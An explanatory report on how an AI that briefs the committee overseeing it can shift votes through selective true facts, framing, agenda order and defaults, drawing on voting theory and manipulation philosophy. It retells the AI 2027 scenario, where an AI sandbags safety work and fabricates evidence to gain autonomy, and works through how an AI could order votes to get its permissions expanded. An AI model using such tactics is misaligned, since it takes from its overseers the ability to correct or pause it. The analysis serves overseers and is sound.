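# An AI's influence over the deliberations of the committee that oversees it

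## The committee, its votes and the AI that advises it

An AI oversight committee is a group of people with authority to permit, restrict, correct or stop an AI system, who decide by a fixed voting rule. It might sit inside the company that builds the system, inside a government, or between the two. Before each decision, its members need a briefing with information, analysis and usually a recommendation. The AI they oversee is often well placed to write one, because it has the records of its own work and can read more of them in an hour than the members could in a year. So the same system may be both the subject of the committee's decisions and the main source of what the committee knows about it. Such an AI can change how members vote even if it tells them only true things.

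The main argument for a committee over a single overseer is that one person can misjudge, take a bribe or give in to pressure, and that anyone who alone commands a very capable AI holds power that nobody checks. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper about boards at AI companies, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier add that a diverse membership makes it more likely that someone will spot an unprecedented risk. They see a board's help with risk assessment as one more layer of defence, but warn that teams that count on the board may assess risks less carefully themselves.

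### Voting rules

Under majority rule, an option passes with more than half the votes. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, often two thirds, and unanimity requires every vote. Multi-key approval requires separate consent from several people before an action can go ahead, much as some vaults open only when two employees each turn a key. The keyholders need not meet or vote together. If all of them must consent, the threshold is the same as for a unanimous vote among them, and the extra safety depends on their not all making the same mistake.

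For a committee of five, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Consents needed to act | Refusals enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 |
| Multi-key, two named keyholders | both keyholders | 1 keyholder |

With *n* members and *q* votes needed, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block an action by withholding support.

The number of votes needed also depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those present. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ten-member board, where six votes make a majority of all members. If only members present count and seven attend, four votes are enough. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, counts members present. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, limits how small the deciding group can get.

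The same paper warns that very high voting thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is the cautious outcome depends on what happens if the committee approves nothing. If an AI's permissions lapse unless the committee renews them, a deadlock stops the AI. If the permissions continue by default and pausing the AI requires a unanimous vote, any single member can block the pause.

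### Five members and three options

This report uses one example throughout. A company uses an AI to write and test its software. The AI can propose any change, but a human engineer must approve each one before it goes live. A committee of five must now choose among three options: expand the AI's permissions so that it can release changes itself, keep the permissions as they are, or pause the AI while outside engineers audit it. An option needs three votes to pass. If none gets three, the current permissions continue.

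Suppose two members want to expand the AI's permissions, two want to pause the AI and one wants to keep things as they are. No option has three votes, so the default applies and the AI keeps its current permissions, the first choice of only one of the five members. If the default were instead that permissions lapse without a fresh approval, the AI would have to stop, even though all five members held the same opinions.

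Or suppose the committee takes a yes-or-no vote on the pause, and four of its five members split two against two. The fifth is then the pivotal member, whose vote decides the outcome. Anyone who wants to change the result only has to persuade that person, and an adviser who knows the members well will probably know who it is.

A committee can make some of this harder by requiring more votes to expand the AI's permissions than to restrict them. For example, it could require all five votes for an expansion but let any two members order a pause. An AI adviser that wanted expansion would then have to persuade every member, but the members are five separate obstacles only if they have some way of reaching different conclusions from one another.

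Everything so far assumes that the AI will do what the committee decides. Such an AI is called corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not manipulate them. Theories differ on why an AI would behave this way and how far its deference should go. If the five vote to pause, a corrigible AI stops, leaves its logs intact for the auditors and does not look for a way to keep running. This compliance is fairly easy to observe, but manipulation is harder to detect, because an AI could obey every vote after writing the briefings so that a pause had little chance of passing.

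### What the AI does for the committee

The AI may hold any of three roles in the committee's work, and each gives the members a different chance of catching a problem.

The AI may supply facts, which in the five-member case would include how many of its changes broke something last quarter, how many the engineers rejected, and what an audit would cost. A member with time and access to the logs can check each figure.

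The AI may make recommendations to the committee. If it recommends expanding its own permissions, members can see that this conclusion comes from the system that would gain them, and they can discount it as people do a salesman's advice.

The AI may also manage the agenda or the discussion. The agenda is the set of options put to the committee, how they are grouped, and the order in which members vote on them. The AI might draft the pause as a two-week suspension or a three-month one, put it first or last, allow ten minutes or forty to discuss it, and write up what the members said. Much of this involves no factual claim, so a member who checks every statement for accuracy may find nothing wrong.

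One document often does all of these jobs. A ten-page paper that ends in a recommendation also contains facts and a list of options. The roles are still worth distinguishing because a committee can give the AI one role without giving it another. It might use the AI's figures but have a human secretary draft the options.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that when one system holds all the roles and people are in a hurry, human supervision can shrink to a rubber stamp, with the machine providing "the framing, alternatives, and default recommendation". The test it proposes is whether the human has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Most of the studies it cites measure people's willingness to use AI advice, or their own reports of using it, and few observe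 reliance in decisions that matter. Older research on automation found that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes reject them after seeing one error.

Depending on an interested party for information is a much older problem than AI. Schuett and colleagues note that many company directors work part-time and rely on information from the managers they are supposed to oversee. They propose an independent ally inside the company, such as internal audit. In the five-member case, the outside engineers could fill that role, but only if the committee votes for the pause that brings them in.

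### AI in briefings today

AI has moved into boardroom work quickly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* describes mid-2024 interviews with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, very few of whom had made AI part of their board duties. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* describes a 2026 survey of 104 directors of American public companies, 82 percent of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. About 30 percent had used it to summarise board books or other meeting materials, and more than half said their company had no guidance on such use. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026) reports similar findings from 777 board members in Norway, where AI already shapes how they prepare and deliberate and most boards have no safeguards on what data goes into it.

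Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) put similar questions to the people who handle boards' paperwork, mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. Of the 73 who answered for public companies, 71 percent did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings. Some commented that management or governance staff, rather than directors, used AI to prepare the board's materials. Only 8 percent reported any expectation that a human would review AI output or check its sources. The two American surveys drew on different companies, so their figures are not directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest that many directors use AI and that most of the officials responsible for their papers don't know whether they do.

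AI is also starting to help set agendas. In advice published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer suggests that company secretaries use AI to help plan meeting agendas, so that priority items get enough time, and to condense long papers into the points directors should digest. This is sensible advice for an overworked secretary, but it also lets the AI influence which items count as priorities and which points are considered worth directors' attention.

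Most of these boards are deciding about something other than the AI that summarized their papers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a closer parallel. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is meant to give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view of how fast AI is building its successors. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and runs none of the measured work fully autonomously.

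The 26 percent figure that a government official reads is Claude's assessment of its own work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

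Nothing suggests that the grading was slanted, and it is hard to see how people could have done all of it by hand. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, who will monitor figures like this one. But the line between AI that collaborates on a task and AI that leads it is a matter of judgement, and a grader who drew it slightly differently would produce a different headline figure without saying anything false.

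The same disclosure includes figures on how much of the AI's activity people see. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to IT之家. People review the roughly 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

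### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagined where an arrangement like this could lead. Their scenario is fiction written as a forecast, and they call much of it guesswork. It is a useful worked example, but not evidence of how real committees behave.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain comes to depend on a model named Agent-4 to run much of its daily operation. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For instance, when they add noise to copies of the model, its performance on some safety research improves, as if it had been putting effort into doing that research badly. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

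Humans brief the committee on both sides of the question. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the scenario's other ending, which branches off at this vote, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members changing sides would turn one result into the other. If continuing required six votes, each of the six members who voted for it was pivotal, because a single defection would have left a tie.

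The AI starts managing the committee only later, and only in the ending where the committee voted to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. With access to the company's internal messages, Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee slow or stop development, and ensures that none appears. It also arranges for the committee to see evidence that encourages trust, some of it fabricated. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool (software for reading what a model is thinking) that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more autonomy.

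That is deception, and most people would condemn it without needing a theory of influence. The harder question is what influence the AI would keep if it never deceived anyone. Suppose Agent-5 could make only true statements and had to answer direct questions honestly. It would lose the fake tool, and a member who asked whether it was loyal to OpenBrain would get an alarming answer. But it would still know from the company's messages what persuades the committee. It could still build polished prototypes of everything that more autonomy would bring, and leave it to somebody else to illustrate the risks. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in passing that Agent-5's advice arguably plays down the arguments for actions against its interests, which it could do without saying anything false. An honest briefing could also open with the considerations that make its job easy in the story: the committee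 looked into this months ago and decided things were probably fine, nothing bad has visibly happened since, and the rival is only a few months behind.

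## What counts as influence without deception

An honest Agent-5 could open its briefing by saying that the rival is a few months behind, or by describing the signs that its predecessor had sabotaged safety research. Both openings would be true. If the committee is more likely to vote to slow down after one than after the other, the choice of opening influences the vote, and the difference between the two probabilities measures how much.

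### Measuring influence

The measure comes from a 1957 political science paper, *The Concept of Power*, in which Dahl uses "power" and "influence" interchangeably. He defines them as the probability that people respond in a certain way when an actor does something, minus the probability that they respond that way when the actor doesn't. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and 0.1 without one, the appeal has a power of 0.3. If a professor politely recommends a book and the student's probability of reading it over the holidays stays unchanged at 0.01, the recommendation has no power. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the probability rises to 0.99, the threat has a power of 0.98.

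When an AI briefs a committee, it makes more sense to compare its briefing with another true one it could have written than with silence, because somebody has to tell the members something. Suppose the company must choose between expanding its AI's permissions, keeping them as they are and pausing the AI. Briefing A would give those outcomes probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and briefing B would give them 25, 35 and 40. By choosing A instead of B, the AI moves fifteen percentage points of probability from the pause to the expansion. The figure would be different if A were compared with another briefing. The most the AI could change an outcome's probability is the difference between the true briefings most and least favourable to that outcome, and that difference may be large even if the AI always picks a briefing in the middle.

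Dahl points out that the measure does not depend on anyone's intentions. It can even be negative, as when a son reliably goes out swimming because his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. An AI's recommendations might have the same effect on committee members who distrust it.

The committee votes once, after reading one version of the briefing, so nobody sees how it would have voted after reading the other. Someone could estimate the difference by giving each version to one of two similar groups of people, but couldn't estimate it from the minutes of a single meeting.

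### How a small shift moves a vote

Suppose five members vote yes or no on expanding the AI's permissions. Each votes yes with probability 0.45, independently of the others. The proposal passes with three, four or five yes votes, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018 = 0.407.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members vote yes, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. If a different briefing raises each member's probability by ten points, to 0.55, the chance of approval rises by nearly nineteen points, to 0.593.

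| Who decides | Approval at 0.45 | Approval at 0.55 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 45% | 55% | 10.0 |
| Five members, three votes needed | 41% | 59% | 18.6 |
| Fifteen members, eight votes needed | 35% | 65% | 30.7 |
| Five members, four votes needed | 13% | 26% | 12.5 |
| Five members, all votes needed | 2% | 5% | 3.2 |

Fifteen people are easier to sway than five here because the briefing changed the members' general lean. A larger committee averages out individual quirks, so its result follows that lean more closely.

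A member's vote decides the outcome only when the others split evenly. If each member is about equally likely to vote either way, the other four members on a committee of five split evenly about 37 percent of the time. Raising one member's chance of voting yes by ten points therefore adds a little under four points to the chance of approval, and doing so for all five adds about nineteen. On a committee of fifteen, the other fourteen split evenly only about 21 percent of the time, but there are three times as many members to shift, so shifting all of them has a larger total effect.

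The effect of the AI's briefing on the outcome depends on the vote being close. If each of five members starts with a 10 percent chance of voting yes and the briefing raises that to 20 percent, the chance of majority approval rises from about 1 percent to about 6 percent. A single member could have changed the result only if the vote was 3–2 and that member was in the majority.

Once four of the five members have settled into a two-two split, moving the fifth from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the probability of the outcome by the full ten percentage points.

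The figures in the table are for members who decide independently after reading the briefing. If all five always voted the same way, they would be equivalent to a single voter, and the change would be ten points again.

### Lies, threats, arguments and procedures

Dahl measures influence by subtracting the probability of an outcome without the influencer's action from its probability with that action. A lie, a threat and an excellent argument could each produce the same difference of fifteen percentage points, so distinguishing them requires other concepts.

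Deception is broader than lying, which requires asserting something you believe is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds wide agreement that a deceiver intends someone to form a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, whether or not the words are false. The paper also gives an example of manipulation by telling the truth, in which someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells the friend about real recent crashes. Similarly, an AI might list three real outages that followed outside audits at other companies, hoping the committee members will conclude that audits cause outages. If the AI doesn't believe that conclusion, it is deceiving them, even though the list is accurate.

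An AI influences the committee without deception when it changes how members vote by choosing among true statements, options or procedures, and isn't trying to create a false belief. Members can't tell whether it is trying to do so by checking the text, because an AI that lists true statements to suggest a pattern it doesn't believe in could write the same list as one that sincerely believes in the pattern.

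*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can evaluate, from coercion, which narrows their options until the only sensible one is the one the coercer wants. It notes that both are usually done openly. An AI that tells the committee a pause will delay next month's release is giving it a reason. An AI that tells the committee it will stop fixing bugs if anyone votes for a pause may be making an honest threat, but it would be causing the harm itself to win the vote.

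An adviser can also change the outcome without changing anyone's mind. The political scientist William Riker called this heresthetic and described it as "structuring the world so you can win" (quoted in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). In a passage quoted in *Comment* (Tulis 1991), Riker contrasts it with rhetoric, which works by persuading people, whereas conviction is secondary or plays no part in heresthetic.

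The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a man who pretends to be suicidal to get admitted to a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who refers him to the ward. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police refer. She does what he wanted without being deceived. A committee member can end up in her position if someone else chose the only two options left for the final vote.

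In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) let an administrator decide how to divide a group of ten into subcommittees and which options each subcommittee considered. The group tended to reach the administrator's preferred result even though no one's preferences changed, and the participants thought the process was fair.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts give different verdicts on the same briefing.

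Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice if they tried. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user.

People seem bad at noticing such steering. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people talk through hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts with one of three AI agents. Two had hidden objectives, and the third, a neutral agent, was meant to benefit the user. In the personal conflicts, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden objective, and in 13 percent after talking to the neutral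 one. At least three quarters of the people who talked to the manipulative agents still called them helpful. These agents could invent facts, and one sometimes did, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of true statements.

The weakness of the hidden-influence account is that most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are usually obvious. An AI that brought up the cost of an audit at every meeting for six months would be nagging openly.

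Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Robert Noggle's 1996 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also includes faulty attention, where someone dwells too much on something less important to the choice. This version suits briefings well, since much of what a briefing does is direct attention. But the trickery view doesn't cover nagging, which needs no trick.

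Another group defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. This definition covers nagging but not misdirection. Some writers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which leaves unexplained what the two have in common. Others doubt that any definition will cover every case.

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this view, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk used to call them careless, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. Suppose an AI puts the cost of the audit on page one because that will win the vote. On Klenk's view, it is manipulating the committee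 even if cost is the best argument available. The same page would be unobjectionable if the AI had put cost first because it was the best argument.

This account is probably the most useful one for an AI adviser, because it can apply even when the AI hides nothing and doesn't want to mislead anyone. Unfortunately, whether it applies depends on why the AI chose each sentence, which the committee members can't tell from the text.

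Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts that researchers might measure separately. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have earned it more reward in training. An AI trained on whether readers approved of its briefings, for example, would have an incentive to win approval by any means that worked, although it might never learn to act on that incentive. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate systematic manipulation from manipulation that happens by chance.

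Carroll and colleagues describe one test of intent, which is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts to keep its influence. A committee could tell the AI that members now read only the last page. It would be reasonable for the AI to move all the important figures there. If it moved only the figures that favour expansion, the members would have some evidence that it was writing to get that result.

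Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they know is unreliable, since the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Harm is even harder to establish. On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying that to a briefing would require knowing what the committee would have decided otherwise and whether that would have turned out worse. An expansion that went well might harm nobody and still be a decision that the AI, in effect, made for the committee.

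### Four hard cases

Suppose a briefing opens by truthfully reporting that a security hole stayed open for nine days last spring because no engineer had approved the AI's repair. Members who read this alarming fact first may be more willing to let the AI release its own changes. Alarming readers is not wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they contain no new information.

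Whether the nine days were typical matters more. If most repairs waited that long, the fact belongs at the top. If four hundred others went through within an hour, the opening draws more attention to the delay than its relevance warrants. Some trickery theorists would call this manipulation only if the AI thought the alarm excessive, while others would require only that the alarm be excessive. The effect on the vote is the same whatever the AI thought. If the AI admitted in a note that the opening favours expansion, members would be on their guard but wouldn't know how much to discount it. A sentence about the other four hundred repairs would help them more.

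Suppose the AI recommends expansion, gives its reasons and is right. It intends to change votes and everyone knows it, so this is ordinarily rational persuasion. But the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that one can manipulate people into making the correct choice for the wrong reason. The members might accept a sound recommendation because a forty-page technical appendix convinced them they weren't competent to disagree.

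Disclosure may be part of the problem. Klenk discusses the philosopher Wang's argument about FICO, the credit score that most American lenders use. Wang argues that because the criteria are public, borrowers come to see them as natural and stop asking whether they are fair, which benefits the lenders. Klenk rejects Wang's explanation that publishing the criteria exploits a vulnerability, but agrees that people can manipulate others by disclosing things if they don't care whether the disclosure reveals any reasons. An AI would be manipulating the committee in this way if it attached the appendix because long appendices end discussions, but not if it did so to let members check the figures.

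In the third case, one member privately asks the AI whether a faulty change has ever got past both the tests and the engineers. The AI answers honestly that two have. The other four members don't ask and never hear the answer. If the member who asked is pivotal, the answer may decide the vote, even if the AI didn't plan it. It would be different if the AI knew that the answer mattered to the other four and kept quiet because they were leaning its way. Disclosure works well here, since sending the answer to all five members removes the difference in what they know. The committee might still wonder why the briefing left out the two failures.

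Finally, the AI may sway the vote without preferring any outcome. For example, it may always list costs before benefits because readers liked that during its training. Even after interacting with the neutral agent in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people in the personal conflicts switched to the best option in 28 percent of cases and to a harmful one in 13 percent. The trial had no group without an AI, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds unaided.

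Philosophers could respond by dropping the requirement of intent, by denying that the habit is manipulation, or by blaming the system's designers for carelessness. Whichever they choose, the committee still has a practical problem, because the habit repeats. If it raises each of five members' chance of voting to approve from 50 to 52 percent, the chance of majority approval rises by almost four percentage points, which changes one or two results over forty evenly balanced votes. The AI can't disclose a habit it doesn't know it has, so somebody would have to find it by comparing briefings.

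### Whether any briefing can be neutral

A defender of the AI might answer that some tilt is unavoidable, so it is unfair to complain about this one. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A briefing has to leave some true things out, put something first and choose some words over others.
2. These choices change how likely members are to vote one way or the other.
3. Influence is a difference between briefings, and no briefing is the natural zero from which to measure it.
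4. So no briefing is neutral.
5. Since the AI must tilt the vote somehow, it does nothing wrong by choosing the tilt.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without removing any option, on similar grounds. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) quotes him as saying that nudges are inevitable and that it is "pointless to wish them away". But he thinks that some nudges have illicit ends, and that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation, so he does not accept anything like step 5.

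Step 1 is hard to dispute. A surgeon describing an operation must give the 90 percent survival rate, the 10 percent death rate, or both in some order. Handing the committee the complete logs wouldn't avoid the problem, because the members would read some parts and not others.

Koralus disputes step 2, at least as a general rule, arguing that for many choices a large class of equivalent framings leads to roughly the same result. Researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects that are both reliable and large, and some of the effects shrink as people gain experience. One analysis found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias.

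This is a good reason not to assume that every change of wording matters, but it concerns different ways of presenting the same facts. A briefing that leaves out the four hundred prompt repairs doesn't present the same facts as one that includes them. Small effects also matter when votes are close. An experiment would need roughly ten thousand people in each group to detect a two-point shift reliably, so the research that Koralus cites could easily miss the shift that changed one or two results in forty.

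Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical man riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, an AI has to open its briefing with something, but that doesn't entitle it to open with whatever will sway the pivotal member.

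Some briefings are fairer than others, even though none is neutral. Suppose the five members would approve the expansion with probability 43 percent if they had a month to read every log. A briefing that leads them to approve it 41 percent of the time serves them better than one that leads them to approve it 59 percent of the time, although both influence them. In practice nobody knows the 43 percent figure, and it may itself depend on which logs the members read first. But the committee can ask whether members on each side accept the briefing as a fair statement of their own case, and whether adding the strongest fact it left out would change anyone's vote. If adding the four hundred prompt repairs turns two members against the expansion, the briefing that omitted the repairs was less fair.

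## Choosing the options and the order of the votes

An AI that chooses what committee members vote on, and in what order, could determine the result even if members on every side accept its briefing as fair. Political scientists call this agenda power. Most of the research on it concerns legislatures, but the mechanism works the same way on a committee of five.

### Majorities that run in a circle

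Call the five members Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve. They must decide whether to expand the AI's permissions, keep them as they are or pause the AI for an audit, and they rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | expand | keep | pause |
| Carla and Dan | keep | pause | expand |
| Eve | pause | expand | keep |

Eve puts the middle option last. She could reasonably think that the AI needs an outside audit and that, without one, the engineers' approvals are a formality that only slows things down.

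In votes between two options at a time, each option loses to one of the others. Expanding beats keeping 3–2, because Ana, Ben and Eve prefer it. Keeping beats pausing 4–1, with only Eve against. Pausing beats expanding 3–2, with the support of Carla, Dan and Eve. So no option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other in a one-against-one majority vote. The majority's preferences run in a circle even though each member's own preferences are consistent.

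Committees often handle three options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. Suppose the members vote sincerely, meaning that at each vote they choose whichever of the two options they prefer. Here, the option left out of the first vote always wins. If they start with expansion against the current permissions, expansion wins and then loses to the pause. If they start with the pause against expansion, the pause wins and then loses to the current permissions. If they start with the current permissions against the pause, the current permissions win and then lose to expansion.

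An AI that wanted expansion would therefore begin by asking "Should we pause, or carry on as we are?", which sounds like the natural question to settle first. Once the committee had voted 4–1 to carry on, the AI could ask whether to extend the permissions, and the extension would pass 3–2.

How often a committee ends up in a cycle like this depends on how its members rank the options. If five people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would occur about 7 percent of the time. Cycles would never occur if they all saw the options as points on a line from permissive to strict and liked an option less the further it lay from their favourite. If Eve had ranked the current permissions second, for example, those permissions would have beaten both alternatives.

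### Members who look ahead

Carla and Dan could anticipate the trick. They like the current permissions best, but if they vote for them over the pause in the first vote, expansion, the option they like least, wins in the end. If they join Eve in voting for the pause instead, it wins the first vote and then beats expansion 3–2. Choosing how to vote based on the final result is called strategic voting. Reasoning backwards from the last vote shows what strategic members will do.

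| First vote | Added last | Result with sincere voting | Result with strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| expand or keep | pause | pause | keep |
| keep or pause | expand | expand | pause |
| pause or expand | keep | keep | expand |

Strategic voting changes which order leads to which result, but each of the three results is still possible under some order. An AI that wanted expansion and expected the members to look ahead would add the current permissions last instead of adding expansion last.

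The AI has to guess correctly whether the members will look ahead. If they do and it adds expansion last, it gets the pause, which it presumably likes least. But looking ahead is difficult for the members. In the keep-or-pause vote, Carla and Dan must both vote against their first choice. If only one of them does, the current permissions win 3–2 and then lose to expansion. Carla and Dan therefore have to know how the other members will vote later, and each must trust the other to do the same.

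Another common procedure is to take a yes-or-no vote on each option in turn and stop as soon as one passes. If these five members vote strategically, whichever option comes first wins. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) argues that earlier theorists underestimated the agenda setter's power because they considered only procedures in which the winner of each vote faces the next option. They had found that strategic voting greatly weakens the agenda setter under those procedures. Many real agendas, including those in the US Congress, take other forms, and the agenda setter has more influence when the theory includes them.

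A fixed rule about the order of votes takes away some of this freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the status quo last, so whatever survives the earlier votes must beat it to pass. On the five-member committee, the pause can't pass under this rule, because it loses to the current permissions 4–1. But the AI can still leave the pause off the list of options and ask only whether to expand the permissions or keep them. Expansion wins that vote 3–2, even if members vote strategically.

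### How far a chain of votes can go

A fourth option could keep the current permissions and also have the engineers write a weekly report that nobody will read. All five members would rank this just below the current permissions alone. Starting from the current permissions, the committee would vote 3–2 for expansion, then 3–2 for the pause over expansion, then 4–1 for the fourth option over the pause. A majority would approve each change, but all five members would prefer the original permissions to the result.

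McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that chains like this can lead almost anywhere when the options vary in more than one way. Suppose the committee must set both the share of changes the AI may release unaided and the number of hours that outside engineers spend auditing it. Each combination is a point on a plane, and each member prefers points closer to their own ideal. A sequence of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other, unless some point beats or ties with all the others, which almost never happens with two or more dimensions.

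*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that the same result generally holds without the assumption about distance, for almost any two points and much more varied preferences. Members' preferences need only be continuous, so that tiny changes in an option don't cause jumps in how much they like it, and no two members may have exactly the same preferences in the area around any point. McKelvey notes that the votes can lead to a point that every member likes less than some available alternative, as in the example of the useless report.

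Feld and colleagues list the conditions that this power depends on. The agenda setter must know every member's preferences. Members must vote sincerely and be willing to vote for a proposal that they prefer only slightly. The rules must not require the status quo to be voted on last, and they must allow the agenda to include any number of options, however different. An AI that has read years of the members' messages and votes may come closer to knowing their preferences than a human chair would. It could also draft a hundred options overnight. But it couldn't make five busy members vote a hundred times, and they would probably become suspicious well before the end.

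Feld and colleagues also show that an agenda setter can move the result more easily in some directions than in others. They draw every line that has no more than half the members' ideal points on either side, and then the smallest circle that touches all these lines, known as the yolk. If the members roughly agree on where the centre lies, the yolk is small. The agenda setter can then easily move the result towards the centre, but moving it outwards requires either a very long agenda or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

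If members look ahead and the whole agenda is fixed in advance, an AI could get fewer options adopted. Feld and colleagues cite a theorem by Shepsle and Weingast that rules out any option the status quo "covers". One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The current permissions cover the useless report, so an AI could not get strategic members to adopt the report by announcing a fixed order of votes. The current permissions don't cover expansion or the pause, and the AI could still get either of them adopted.

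### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter who can make only one proposal doesn't need a cycle to influence the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a proposer who alone decides what goes to a vote, while the voters can only accept the proposal or get a default. They had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who ask for the largest budget the voters will approve and may sincerely believe that schools need more money.

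In this example, the AI's permissions range from 0, where it may change nothing, to 10, where it may release anything without approval. The five members' ideal levels are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own. The median member's ideal is 4, which would beat any other level in a head-to-head vote. The default is 2, and the AI wants the highest level it can get.

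The AI proposes 6. The median member, at 4, is equally far from 6 and the default of 2, and so is just willing to accept (an AI that didn't want to rely on a tie could propose 5.9). The members at 6 and 9 also vote in favor, and the proposal passes 3–2. If the default were 0, the AI could propose 8, since 8 and 0 are also equally far from 4. The next table shows the level the AI ends up with for other defaults, and the results if the committee required four votes.

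| Default | Result when three votes are enough | Result when four votes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The worse the default is for the members, the more the proposer can get. If the default is at or above the median member's ideal, the proposer gains nothing, because a majority would reject anything higher.

This complicates the case for letting an AI's permissions lapse unless the committee renews them. If the AI drafts the renewal and the members can't amend it, the default is 0 and the AI can ask for 8. With a default of 2, it could get only 6, which every member except the one at 9 would prefer to 8. Romer and Rosenthal found the same apparent paradox in public finance, where most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them.

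They suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. A school board there could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. The limit depended on a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year, so districts had very different defaults that had little to do with what their voters wanted at the time. The model predicts that, among districts with defaults below what the median voter wanted, those with lower defaults would approve higher budgets, other things being equal.

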